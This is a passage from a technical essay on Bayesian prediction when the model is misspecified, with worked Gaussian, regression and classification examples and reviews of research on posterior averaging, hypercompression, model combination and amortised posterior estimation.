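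This expression equals $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{posterior})/n$ plus a term that does not depend on $Q$, so it is smallest when $Q$ is the posterior. As $n$ grows, the second term of the original expression vanishes, and the first approaches the members' expected loss averaged over $Q$. An average cannot be lower than its smallest entry, so the minimizing $Q$ puts all its weight on the best single model.

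A forecaster who issues the mixture receives a different loss. Javeed, Kouri and colleagues (2026), in *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference*, set the two side by side for an outcome $x$:

$$\int-\ln p_\theta(x)\,dQ(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\ln\int p_\theta(x)\,dQ(\theta)$$

The averaging gain is the average of the members' log losses minus the log loss of their averaged forecast. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).

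In the example of the fair coin, both hypotheses have an expected loss of 0.837 nats. Every weighting of the two therefore has the same average loss, so the first term of the minimisation does not favour any weighting. But the loss of the mixture depends on the weights, and equal weights reduce it to 0.693 nats. This averaging gain of 0.144 nats does not enter the quantity that Bayes' rule minimises. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif et al., 2025) introduces posteriors that instead minimise the loss of the averaged forecast.

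### Three kinds of misspecification

McLatchie and colleagues call a misspecified model class non-trivially misspecified if some mixture of its members has a lower expected loss than the best single model, and trivially misspecified if none does. Convex recovery is the special case of non-trivial misspecification in which some mixture equals the true distribution. The classification depends on the loss as well as the model class.

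Under log loss, a simple test separates trivial from non-trivial misspecification. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the weight from θ* to another value θ changes the expected loss by approximately

$$-\varepsilon\left(\mathrm E_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)}\right]-1\right)$$

If the expected ratio exceeds 1 for some θ, the move lowers the loss and the misspecification is non-trivial. If the expected ratio is at most 1 for every θ, no mixture can beat the best single model. By Jensen's inequality, a mixture's expected log-ratio to that model is at most the logarithm of its expected ratio, which is at most zero.

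For the class $N(\theta,1)$ and the truth $N(0,\tau^2)$, the expected likelihood ratio of member $\theta$ to the best member, $\theta=0$, is $\exp[\theta^2(\tau^2-1)/2]$. The misspecification is therefore trivial if $\tau^2$ is below 1 and non-trivial if it is above 1. Mixing these distributions can only widen the forecast, which helps when the members are too narrow ($\tau^2>1$) and hurts when they are too wide ($\tau^2<1$).

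A mixture of models can be closer to the truth than any single model without matching it exactly. Suppose the outcomes come equally often from $N(-3,\,0.25)$ and $N(3,\,0.25)$. The best single model, $N(0,1)$, is 4.13 nats from the truth, while an equal mixture of $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$ is only 0.32 nats away. No mixture can match the truth exactly, because each component has variance 1 and each peak has variance 0.25.

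McLatchie and colleagues illustrate the categories with linear regression. When a coefficient switches at random between 2 and −2, a mixture of two regressions recovers the truth. They call misspecification trivial when the noise has heavier tails than the model allows, because the coefficients keep their meaning. They ran these comparisons with a loss based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. Under log loss, the heavy-tailed case is not trivial by their definition. Their noise follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes the expected ratio in the test above infinite. Some mixture therefore has a lower log loss than any single regression, even though the coefficients remain usable.

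### A Gaussian model with the wrong variance

The class $N(\theta,1)$ with truth $N(0,\tau^2)$ is simple enough to work out exactly. With a flat prior, the plug-in forecast is $N(\bar x,1)$ and the posterior predictive is $N(\bar x,1+1/n)$, as before. The average $\bar x$ now has variance $\tau^2/n$, so the expected loss of a forecast $N(\bar x,v)$ is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{\tau^2(1+1/n)}{2v}$$

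The plug-in forecast therefore has an expected loss $\tau^2/(2n)$ above that of the best single model, $N(0,1)$. For the posterior predictive the excess is $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/n)$, whatever τ² is. Averaging beats plugging in only if

$$\tau^2>n\ln(1+1/n)$$

The threshold is 0.693 after one observation and 0.953 after ten, and it approaches 1 as the data accumulate. The table gives the expected KL divergence from the truth in nats.

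| True variance τ² | Observations | Plug-in | Posterior predictive | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.331 | 0.366 | 0.318 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 0.319 | 0.323 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.007 | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

After ten observations, averaging does worse than the point estimate by 0.035 nats when τ² = 0.25 and better by 0.152 nats when τ² = 4. When τ² = 0.25, the model already overstates the noise, and averaging widens its predictions further.

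Misspecification can also increase the advantage of averaging over a plug-in prediction. That advantage is about $1/(4n^2)$ nats if the model's variance is right ($\tau^2 = 1$). If the variance is wrong, it is about $(\tau^2-1)/(2n)$, which shrinks much more slowly as $n$ grows. After 100 observations, averaging is better by 0.000025 nats if $\tau^2 = 1$ and by 0.015 nats if $\tau^2 = 4$.

Suppose the data come from $N(0,4)$ and the model class is $N(\theta,1)$. As data accumulate, the posterior predictive and the point estimate's forecast both approach the best single model, $N(0,1)$, which has a KL divergence of 0.807 nats from the truth. Mixing the models with θ distributed as $N(0,3)$ would recover the truth exactly, because their errors cancel when their forecasts are averaged. But Bayes' rule weights each model by its own fit, and the models in that mixture are on average 2.307 nats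 from the truth, so the posterior moves away from the mixture and concentrates on the best single model.

The threshold also depends on how many outcomes the forecaster predicts jointly. For the next $m$ observations, averaging beats the plug-in prediction if τ² exceeds $(n/m)\ln(1+m/n)$. With τ² = 0.25 and $n = 10$, the plug-in prediction is better for the next observation, but averaging is better by 0.051 nats for a joint forecast of the next hundred. Over that many outcomes, allowing for the shared error in $\bar x$ helps the forecast more than the extra width harms it.

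### Correcting the posterior's spread

In the Gaussian example, $\bar x$ varies between datasets with variance τ²/n, but the posterior has variance 1/n regardless of τ². Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) use this model to show that a posterior interval can contain θ*, the best value of θ, almost never or almost always. The 95 per cent interval contains θ* in only 67 per cent of datasets when τ² = 4 and in more than 99.9 per cent when τ² = 0.25.

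The same mismatch occurs in other models. Let $J$ be the variance of the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at θ*, and $K$ the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood there. The posterior variance is approximately $K^{-1}/n$, while the variance of the MLE is approximately $K^{-1}JK^{-1}/n$ (the sandwich variance). The two agree if the model is well-specified, because then $J=K$. In the Gaussian example, $J=\tau^2$ and $K=1$.

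Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposed replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred at the MLE with the sandwich variance. He showed that this generally lowers the risk of inferences about θ* in large samples. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, extended the result to prediction, proving that averaging over Müller's distribution never has a higher asymptotic KL risk than averaging over the ordinary posterior.

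With τ² known, the sandwich predictive in the Gaussian example is $N(\bar x,1+\tau^2/n)$. If τ² = 4 and $n=10$, its expected divergence from the truth is 0.547 nats, against 0.855 for the ordinary posterior predictive and 0.807 for the best single model. It beats the best single model because its extra width partly makes up for the model's small variance. That extra width shrinks as data accumulate, so the divergence rises to 0.769 after 100 observations and 0.803 after 1,000. If τ² = 0.25 and $n=10$, the sandwich predictive has a divergence of 0.340, which is better than the ordinary predictive's 0.366 but worse than the plug-in's 0.331.

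The bootstrap also estimates the spread from the data. The forecaster draws new datasets from the observed one with replacement, computes the MLE for each, and averages the plug-in forecasts. In the Gaussian example, the resampled means vary around $\bar x$ with a variance close to τ²/n, so the forecast is close to the sandwich predictive. Fushiki, in *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models*, proved that bootstrap prediction asymptotically has a lower KL loss than Bayesian prediction when the model is wrong. Bootstrap prediction also averages over parameter values, so the result supports changing the weights rather than using a point estimate.

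Li and colleagues also compare the ordinary posterior predictive with the plug-in prediction for jointly forecasting a new sample as large as the first. They prove that averaging predicts better if the trace of $JK^{-1}$ is at least the number of parameters, $k$. Their risk formulas imply that the trace only needs to exceed $k\ln2$, or about $0.69k$. In the Gaussian example the trace is τ², so this weaker condition gives the same threshold as the formula above with $m=n$.

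They expect their condition to hold in most cases, because standard errors that allow for misspecification are usually larger than ordinary ones. This is an observation about applied work, not a theorem, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, suppose a regression has one coefficient, half the inputs are 1 and half are 3, and the model assumes a constant noise variance of 2. If the true variance is 1 at the small inputs and 3 at the large ones, the trace is 1.4 and averaging beats the plug-in by 0.35 nats over the new sample. If the variances are reversed, the trace is 0.6 and the plug-in does better by 0.05 nats. The estimate depends mostly on the large inputs, where the noise in the second case is below the assumed variance, so the estimate is more precise than the posterior implies.

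### What survives misspecification

The averaging gain is never negative, even when no hypothesis in the model class is true. For any outcome and any weights, a mixture's log loss is never higher than the average log loss of its members under the same weights.

A mixture can still do worse than its best member. If a coin's true probability of heads is 3/4, an equal mixture of the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. The two members have losses of 1.112 and 0.562, so the mixture's loss is lower than their average of 0.837 but higher than the better member's.

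The guarantee also does not determine whether averaging beats a plug-in prediction, because a good point estimate usually predicts better than a typical draw from the posterior. In the Gaussian example with τ² = 0.25 and ten observations, a θ drawn from the posterior has an expected loss 0.063 nats above that of the best single model. The excess is 0.048 for the posterior predictive and 0.013 for the plug-in prediction at the posterior mean.

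The second guarantee concerns a forecaster who predicts outcomes one at a time and updates after each. Multiplying the successive posterior predictive probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence averaged over the prior. With a finite set of hypotheses, that average is at least the prior probability of any hypothesis times the probability that the hypothesis gives to the sequence. Taking logarithms gives

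$$-\sum_{t=1}^n\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\;\le\;-\sum_{t=1}^n\ln p_\theta(x_t)+\ln\frac1{p(\theta)}$$

The total loss therefore exceeds that of the best hypothesis in hindsight by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. With two hypotheses of equal prior probability, the excess is at most 0.693 nats, however long the sequence.

With a continuous parameter, the excess typically grows with the logarithm of $n$. For a coin with a uniform prior, it is at most $\ln(n+1)$, or 6.9 nats over 1,000 flips. This holds for every sequence of heads and tails, including one from a machine that tends to repeat its last result. The MLE plug-in has no such bound, because its loss can be infinite.

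The bound compares the Bayesian average with the best single hypothesis, which may predict poorly. For the fair coin with hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4, the average's total loss stays within 0.693 nats of the better hypothesis's loss, but over 1,000 flips its expected total loss is about 130 nats higher than that of always forecasting 1/2. The bound also applies only to total loss, so individual forecasts can be bad.

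If the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, a forecaster can turn the bound on total excess loss into a bound for a new outcome by averaging the forecasts made after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n-1$ observations. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss of this average exceeds that of the best single model by at most the total bound divided by $n$. In the coin example with a uniform prior, the excess is at most 0.0069 nats after 1,000 flips.

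### Misspecified logistic regression

In logistic regression, forecasters restricted to plug-in predictions can need far more data than unrestricted ones to approach the best single model. Let $d$ be the number of coefficients, and let $R$ and $B$ bound the lengths of the input and coefficient vectors. The product $BR$ limits how confident a forecast can be. With $BR=10$, a predicted probability can be as high as 0.99995.

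Confident forecasts cause the difficulty. The curvature of the log loss at a forecast probability $r$ is $r(1-r)$, which is almost zero when $r$ is near 0 or 1. Surprising outcomes at such inputs are equally rare if the model is right, but they can be common if it is wrong, and each one strongly affects coefficients that the other data barely constrain. The ratio of $J$ to $K$ can then be very large, and the MLE's excess loss grows with it.

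Earlier work had shown that when a method learns at a fast rate using only forecasts from within the model class, its excess loss can grow exponentially with $B$, the maximum length of the coefficient vector. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) proved in *Logistic Regression: The Importance of Being Improper* that forecasting from outside the class avoids this problem. An "improper" forecast is one that no single member of the class could give, and the term is unrelated to improper priors. Their method takes a Bayesian average, with a uniform prior, of the forecasts of all coefficient vectors up to length $B$, weighting each by its past performance. The bound on its total excess loss grows only logarithmically with $B$.

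Mourtada and Gaïffas (2022), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation and logistic regression*, reached a similar conclusion without a posterior. For each new input, their method fits the model twice, once with the new case added as a success and once as a failure. It takes the probability that each fit gives to its own added outcome and rescales the two to sum to 1. If the added case can easily change the fit, both probabilities are high and the forecast moves towards 1/2.

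The excess loss of this method over the best single model is at most of order $(d+B^2R^2)/n$. No plug-in method can in general do better than the smaller of $BR/\sqrt n$ and $d\,e^{BR}/n$. With ten coefficients, $BR=10$ and 10,000 observations, the rates are 0.011 for this method and 0.1 for plug-in methods, ignoring constants. The plug-in rate improves to order $1/n$ only when the sample is large compared with $e^{BR}$, which is about 22,000 here.

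These results concern the worst case, and the MLE may do much better on an ordinary dataset. They also measure performance relative to the best logistic model, so they do not guarantee a good forecast if every logistic model is poor. The second method does not average over parameters, so the advantage comes from using forecasts outside the model class, and averaging is one way to produce them.

### The probability of a parameter value that is false

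If every hypothesis in the class is false, the probability that any one of them is true should be zero, so the posterior cannot represent that probability. Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, defends using Bayes' rule with a model the forecaster believes is wrong, provided the forecaster identifies which parameter value is of interest. A natural choice is θ*, in which case the prior and posterior describe beliefs about which member of the class is closest to the truth.

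The posterior is difficult to interpret as the probability that θ is the closest member of the model class to the truth, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of the data if θ is true. The probability of the data if θ is merely the closest member depends on what the truth is, so the model does not supply it. As a result, a 95 per cent interval for the closest member, θ*, can contain it only 67 per cent of the time.

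The closest member of the model class may also fail to answer the analyst's question. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) points out that guarantees about best-fitting values do not establish how those values relate to the economic quantities of interest. For example, if an outcome equals the square of an input and an analyst fits a straight line, the best slope is 1 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A posterior can concentrate tightly on either slope, even though each depends on the input distribution. Covariate shift can therefore change which single model is best, although it is harmless to the guarantee in a well-specified model.

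McLatchie and colleagues interpret their own posteriors differently, taking the weight on a parameter value to reflect the share of the data that the value describes best. Under this interpretation, uncertainty about θ need not disappear as data accumulate.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, treat the prior and likelihood together as an assumption to test, and reject the idea that the posterior measures which model is true. An analyst computes the posterior, simulates new datasets from the fitted model and looks for systematic differences from the real data. In the Gaussian example with τ² = 4, ten observations would typically have a sample variance of about 4, but the fitted model would produce a variance that large in only about one simulated dataset in 25,000. The analyst could then make the variance a second unknown parameter, so that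 the model class contains $N(0,4)$ and the posterior predictive approaches the truth as data accumulate.

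## Simulations in which the model is known to be wrong

Researchers who simulate data know the true distribution, so they can measure how much a wrong model worsens predictions at each sample size. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) did this for regressions with up to 50 inputs in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A wrong assumption about the noise made the predicted means much less accurate, even though the model class contained the correct means.

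### A regression with unequal noise

Grünwald and van Ommen toss a fair coin for each observation. After heads, all 50 inputs and the outcome are exactly 0. After tails, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is

$$y=0.1\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\,1/20)$$

About half the observations are easy points with no noise, and the rest are hard points with a noise variance of 1/20. Every model in the class assumes the same noise variance at all points.

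The class consists of 51 regressions, each with an intercept and the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50. The averaged forecast averages over the posterior for the number of inputs, the coefficients and the noise variance. The prior favours small regressions, giving four inputs 42 times the probability of fifty. The best single model has four inputs, coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40, which is the average over easy and hard points. It predicts the correct mean everywhere, and only its noise model is wrong.

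Over 30 simulated datasets, the posterior moved towards regressions with more and more inputs as the sample grew. In the supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen report that the averaged forecast had about three times the squared error of the best single model until the sample reached 100 observations. The best single model has an expected squared error of 0.025, so the averaged forecast's was around 0.075. Always predicting 0 would have given 0.045. The posterior was also overconfident, because it implied a smaller squared error than the forecasts had.

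In a control experiment, every point was hard and had a noise variance of 1/40, so the model class was well-specified. The averaged forecast did very well in this experiment.

In another version, the inputs are polynomials of a single number between −1 and 1, and the true curve is flat at 0. With 100 observations, about half of them easy points that lay exactly on the true curve, the averaged forecast overfitted. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points, the same method predicted well.

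### Why a poor fit can have a low log loss

A regression with a small noise variance gives a high probability density to the outcome 0 at an easy point. Cutting the variance tenfold lowers the log loss there by 1.15 nats, or 58 nats over 50 easy points. With four inputs, the regression's errors at the hard points are too large for a small variance. With 50 inputs, it can fit the noise at up to about 50 hard points, so a small variance works. The extra coefficients don't affect its predictions at the easy points, where every input is 0.

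Averaging many such regressions produces a forecast whose variance, unlike that of any single regression, changes with the inputs as the true variance does. The regressions nearly agree at the easy points, so the averaged forecast is narrow there. At the hard points their coefficients matter and they disagree, so the forecast is wide. The averaged forecast can therefore be closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single model. This is non-trivial misspecification, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "bad."

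A smaller example shows how a forecast can do well on log loss and badly on squared error. Suppose a single input is 0 in half the cases and 1 or −1 in the others. The outcome is always 0 when the input is 0, and otherwise comes from N(0, 1/20). The best single regression has a coefficient of 0 and a noise variance of 1/40. The table compares it with two other forecasts. One averages over regressions that have a noise variance of 1/400 and coefficients distributed as N(0.316, 0.1475). The other is a plug-in prediction that uses the mean coefficient, 0.316. Some log losses are negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

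| Forecast | Log loss, input 0 | Log loss, input ±1 | Mean log loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | −0.926 | 0.074 | −0.426 | 0.025 |
| Averaged forecast | −2.077 | 0.470 | −0.803 | 0.075 |
| Plug-in at the mean coefficient | −2.077 | 27.923 | 12.923 | 0.075 |

The averaged forecast has three times the squared error of the best single model, but its log loss is 0.378 nats lower per observation. This cannot happen with a single regression. If a regression has noise variance $\sigma^2$ and expected squared error $R$, its expected log loss is

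$$\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

For a given $R$, this is smallest at $\sigma^2=R$, where it equals $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi R)+\tfrac12$. A single regression with nearly the lowest log loss of any single regression must therefore also have nearly the lowest squared error. The formula does not apply to a mixture of regressions, so a low log loss is little evidence of how accurate the mixture's mean prediction is.

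### Hypercompression

In one simulated dataset, Grünwald and van Ommen found that the averaged forecasts had a lower total log loss than the best single model until about 100 observations. The gap was more than 30 nats at around 90 observations. They call this hypercompression, because in information theory a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data.

The bound on total loss from the previous section limits how far the averaged forecasts can fall behind the best single model, but not how far they can get ahead of it. Here the limit is about $3\ln n$ plus a constant, or roughly 14 nats after 100 observations.

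If the best single model were true, the averaged forecasts would almost never have a large lead over it. Let $\bar f$ be the probability density that the averaged forecasts give to the whole dataset, and $f_\theta$ the density under the true model. The ratio $\bar f/f_\theta$ has expected value at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it reaches $e^K$ (a log-score lead of $K$) is at most $e^{-K}$, or about one in ten trillion for $K=30$. Such a lead is overwhelming evidence against the model or the prior, but a forecaster does not know which single model is best and so cannot compute the lead directly.

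The lead stopped growing when the number of hard points, which make up half of the sample, reached about 50, the number of inputs. With more hard points than that, no regression in the class can pass through all of them, which fits the explanation above.

McLatchie and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the posterior predictive is no longer optimal when the model is wrong. A better mixture than the posterior's may well exist. But the averaged forecast had lower log loss than every individual regression in the class over the first hundred observations, so the experiments don't support using one regression instead.

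### Point estimates from the same data

The experiments also don't show that a point estimate from the same posterior has a lower squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen also ran a version with only the 50-input regression, where the averaged forecast and the plug-in prediction have the same squared error, as in the linear Gaussian model. Both did badly and recovered very slowly as data accumulated.

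Grünwald and van Ommen found that using only the most probable of the 51 regressions was consistently a little worse than averaging over all of them. In the polynomial version, maximum likelihood overfitted more than the Bayesian average. Selecting the number of inputs with AIC or BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, also failed badly on these data.

On log loss, averaging over the posterior did far better than plugging in the posterior mean until about 100 observations, as in the small example. On squared error, averaging was about as good as a point estimate. Predictions suffered because the posterior was centred on the wrong coefficients. Müller's sandwich correction would not fix this, because with these priors it changes the posterior's spread but not its mean.

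Grünwald and van Ommen weakened the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. Choosing the power by cross-validation worked well with squared error as the criterion, but not with log loss, because hypercompression lowers log loss. Their own method for choosing it, SafeBayes, also predicted well. They say that ordinary Bayesian averaging is fine for a forecaster whose goal is low log loss.

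### How contrived the data are

Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen". In the first version of the paper (2014), they wrote that the failure "may not be very surprising" and that its relevance to real data needed further study. Few real datasets have half their observations at exactly the same point with no noise.

The failure persisted with uniform inputs and with polynomials, and on a smaller scale when the easy points had a little noise. Several other priors did not prevent it. One prior from the applied literature worked well when half the points were easy, but failed badly when the share was slightly higher. Fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 prevented the failure, because the regressions could then no longer gain from a small variance.

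The 2017 paper also cites a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and in air pollution measurements from London. The noise in both datasets appears to vary. SafeBayes predicted substantially better than ordinary Bayesian averaging on this data. The problem therefore also occurs outside simulations, but two datasets are too few to show how common it is.

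A better noise model should remove the failure. With one variance for the easy points and another for the hard ones, the regressions could predict the easy points confidently without fitting noise. An analyst could also discover the problem from the fitted model, because a forecast whose variance changes sharply with the inputs contradicts the assumption of constant noise. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that an analyst who wants to understand the data should revise the model. They are concerned with cases such as spam filtering, where people knowingly use a wrong model because some member of it predicts well enough. The experiments show that a Bayesian posterior may not concentrate on that member in a reasonable time.

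### What happens as the sample grows

With a finite number of inputs, the posterior eventually recovers and concentrates around the best single model. Recovery took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50, although the best model was the same. In the well-specified control, doubling the number of inputs made almost no difference.

Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but have not proved, that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would never recover, which is why "inconsistency" is in the title. They do show that this case violates the conditions of one general theorem that guarantees recovery. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that a Bayesian posterior can fail permanently in a related but more artificial classification problem.

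Recovery improves the squared error but removes the advantage on log loss. In the small example, a posterior concentrated around the best single model would cut the squared error from 0.075 to 0.025 but raise the log loss from −0.803 to −0.426.

### When one hypothesis gets nearly all the weight

In the regression experiments, mixing many different models improved the averaged forecast, but in earlier classification experiments the posterior mixed too few. Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, averaged sets of classification rules learned from different subsets of the data and found that simpler ways of combining them were more accurate. For foreign currency trading rules, averaging over every possible rule usually gave the same result as using the single best one. The posterior gave very unequal weights to rules whose accuracy differed only slightly, and often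 only one rule had any influence.

*Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000) compared Bayesian averaging of rule sets with two simpler methods. One was bagging, which trains each model on a resampled copy of the data and gives each an equal vote. Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates, which Domingos attributed to overfitting, a problem many people had believed Bayesian averaging avoided.

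The weights are so unequal because of how the likelihood treats errors. If a hypothesis predicts classes with error probability ε and gets $r$ of $n$ examples right, its likelihood is $(1-\varepsilon)^r\varepsilon^{\,n-r}$. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, by Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of two classifiers that get 95 and 94 of 100 examples right. With ε set to each classifier's own error rate, the better one gets 17 times the weight, even though a difference of one answer in a hundred can easily be luck. With 1,000 examples and the same accuracies, the ratio would be about two trillion.

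Minka (2002) replied in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that these results are unsurprising. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and its weights express only uncertainty about which one. Minka calls this "soft model selection". Combining models is a different task, because a vote among several models can represent a rule that none of them can represent alone.

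Minka illustrates this with three overlapping circles. A point's true class is "o" if the point lies inside at least two of them, and each hypothesis labels a point "o" if it lies inside one particular circle. An equal vote among the three is always right. With little data, Bayesian averaging weights the circles almost equally and does well. As data accumulate, the weight shifts to the circle with the lowest error rate, and accuracy falls. Minka notes that this happens even with error rates as close as 20 and 19.99 per cent.

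The posterior weight can settle on the wrong hypothesis long before it settles on the right one. Suppose the two hypotheses disagree on a tenth of the cases and there are two classes. After 100,000 examples, the better hypothesis is expected to have ten more correct answers, but chance typically moves the difference by about 100, so it is ahead in only about 54 per cent of datasets. With ε at 0.2, each extra correct answer multiplies the posterior odds by 4, so a lead of ten multiplies them by about a million. The posterior therefore usually puts almost all its weight on one hypothesis, and in nearly half of datasets that is the worse one.

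As a remedy, Minka suggests keeping Bayes' rule but changing the hypotheses, so that each is a weighted combination of the original models. Monteith and colleagues tested this on 50 public datasets, treating each of 59,049 ways of weighting the votes of ten decision trees as a hypothesis.

| Method | Mean accuracy over 50 datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 82.37 |
| Bagging | 82.79 |
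| Boosting | 83.62 |
| Bayesian averaging of the ten trees | 81.64 |
| Bayesian averaging of weighted combinations | 83.93 |

Averaging over the combinations was significantly better than using a single tree or averaging over the ten trees. It was not significantly better than bagging, or than boosting, which trains each new tree to focus on earlier errors. The table makes ordinary Bayesian averaging look worse than it usually was, because two datasets account for about 70 per cent of its shortfall against bagging. On many of the others, the two methods were nearly level.

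Bayesian averaging should do better when the data leave doubt about which model is best. Davidson and Fan, in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, created such doubt by randomly changing 20 per cent of the class labels in the training data. On all five datasets, two kinds of model averaging had lower error rates than bagging and boosting. On a wine dataset, the rates were about 26 per cent for averaging, 34 for bagging and 38 for boosting. Neither kind calculated posterior weights. One averaged trees with randomly chosen splits, and the other averaged trees trained on artificial datasets drawn from a simple fitted model. Both avoided the very unequal weights that Domingos found, so their success is better evidence for spreading the weight over many models than for weighting them by Bayes' rule.

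## Simulations in which the model is right but the posterior is approximate

If a simulation draws each parameter from the prior and each dataset from the resulting model, the model and the prior are exactly right. Averaging predictions over the exact posterior then gives the lowest expected loss, so a point estimate can have lower expected loss only if the posterior used for averaging is inaccurate. Under log loss, averaging over an approximate posterior beats a plug-in prediction only if the averaged prediction is closer to the exact posterior predictive.

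In simulations by Mittal and colleagues, averaging over accurate posteriors usually gave lower error than point estimates did, but averaging over posteriors estimated by a neural network usually gave higher error.

### Forward and reverse KL

The direction of the KL divergence determines which member $q$ of an approximating family, such as the Gaussians, is closest to the posterior $p$. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the posterior, so it is large when $q$ gives little probability to values that are likely under the posterior. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over $q$, so it is large when $q$ gives probability to values that are very unlikely under the posterior.

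For example, suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, which has two peaks. The table compares two Gaussian approximations, one that covers both peaks and one that covers a single peak.

| Approximation | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0,10)$ | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| $N(3,1)$ | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Minimising forward KL gives a wide Gaussian that puts 25 per cent of its probability within 1 of zero, where the posterior puts only 2 per cent. Minimising reverse KL gives a Gaussian that covers only one of the posterior's two peaks.

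Forward and reverse KL also give different results when the posterior has one peak but the approximation ignores correlations. Suppose two regression coefficients each have a posterior variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best diagonal Gaussian, which treats them as independent, keeps each variance at 1 under forward KL and shrinks each to 0.19 under reverse KL. The prediction at the input (1, 1) depends on the sum of the coefficients, and the prediction at (1, −1) depends on their difference.

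| Quantity | Exact variance | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the coefficients | 3.8 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Difference of the coefficients | 0.2 | 2 | 0.38 |

The forward-KL forecast is ten times too wide at (1, −1) but too narrow at (1, 1). The reverse-KL forecast is ten times too narrow at (1, 1), so it resembles a plug-in prediction there. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes underestimating variance and missing peaks as the standard failures of variational methods that treat parameters as independent.

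### Equivalent peaks in neural networks

Neural networks have posteriors with a huge number of peaks because many settings of the weights give the same forecasts. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change the output, and a layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion orderings.

With some activation functions, such as tanh, reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a network with a single tanh unit predicts $b\tanh(ax)$. If $a=b=2$ fits the data well, then $a=b=-2$ fits equally well, and the posterior has a peak at each.

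The exact posterior predictive averages over both peaks, but both give the same predictions, so keeping only one loses nothing. A reverse-KL Gaussian around (2, 2) correctly predicts roughly $2\tanh(2x)$. A diagonal Gaussian fitted by forward KL has a mean of zero for both weights and treats them as independent, so its average prediction is 0 at every input. Averaging over a standard normal prior, without using the data, also gives 0.

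Mittal and colleagues found this failure in networks with two hidden layers of tanh units. In regression with 25 inputs, the forward-KL Gaussian had a squared error of 26.7, the same as random draws from the prior. The reverse-KL Gaussian had an error of 23.0, and the MAP point estimate had an error of 20.8.

### Amortisation error

MCMC must be rerun for every new dataset, whereas an amortised estimator does most of its computation once, during training. Its amortisation error is the expected KL divergence between the exact posterior and the network's approximation of it.

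The direction of the KL divergence determines how the network is trained. With forward KL, the trainer draws a parameter from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and adjusts the network to give that parameter a higher probability, so the training data must be simulated from the assumed model. With reverse KL, the trainer draws parameters from the network's own output and scores them by prior times likelihood, which works for datasets from any source. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compares both approaches and recommends reverse KL for prediction.

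They also show how much the network's architecture matters. For a linear regression with 100 inputs, they used reverse KL to train three kinds of network to output a posterior from a flexible family. A single draw from the posterior had a squared error of 29.4 with a transformer, 61.3 with a recurrent network, which reads the observations one at a time, and 76.4 with a network that processes each observation separately and adds the results. The exact posterior, approximating family and training objective were the same in all three cases, so the differences in error come from the networks.

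### Point estimates against amortised posteriors

Mittal and colleagues compared 11 amortised estimators on 88 tasks. The tasks involved estimating the mean of a Gaussian, the centres of a mixture of Gaussians, and the parameters of linear models and neural networks for regression and classification. Every parameter had a standard normal prior, and the regressions had a noise variance of 0.25. The simulated data always came from the assumed model and prior.

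All the estimators were transformers that read a dataset of 64 to 128 observations. Two gave point estimates, the MLE and the MAP. Three gave a diagonal Gaussian, trained with forward KL, reverse KL or an equal combination of the two. Three used normalising flows, which reshape a simple distribution through learned, reversible steps, trained with the same three objectives. The last three were diffusion-style models, which learn to turn random noise into posterior samples.

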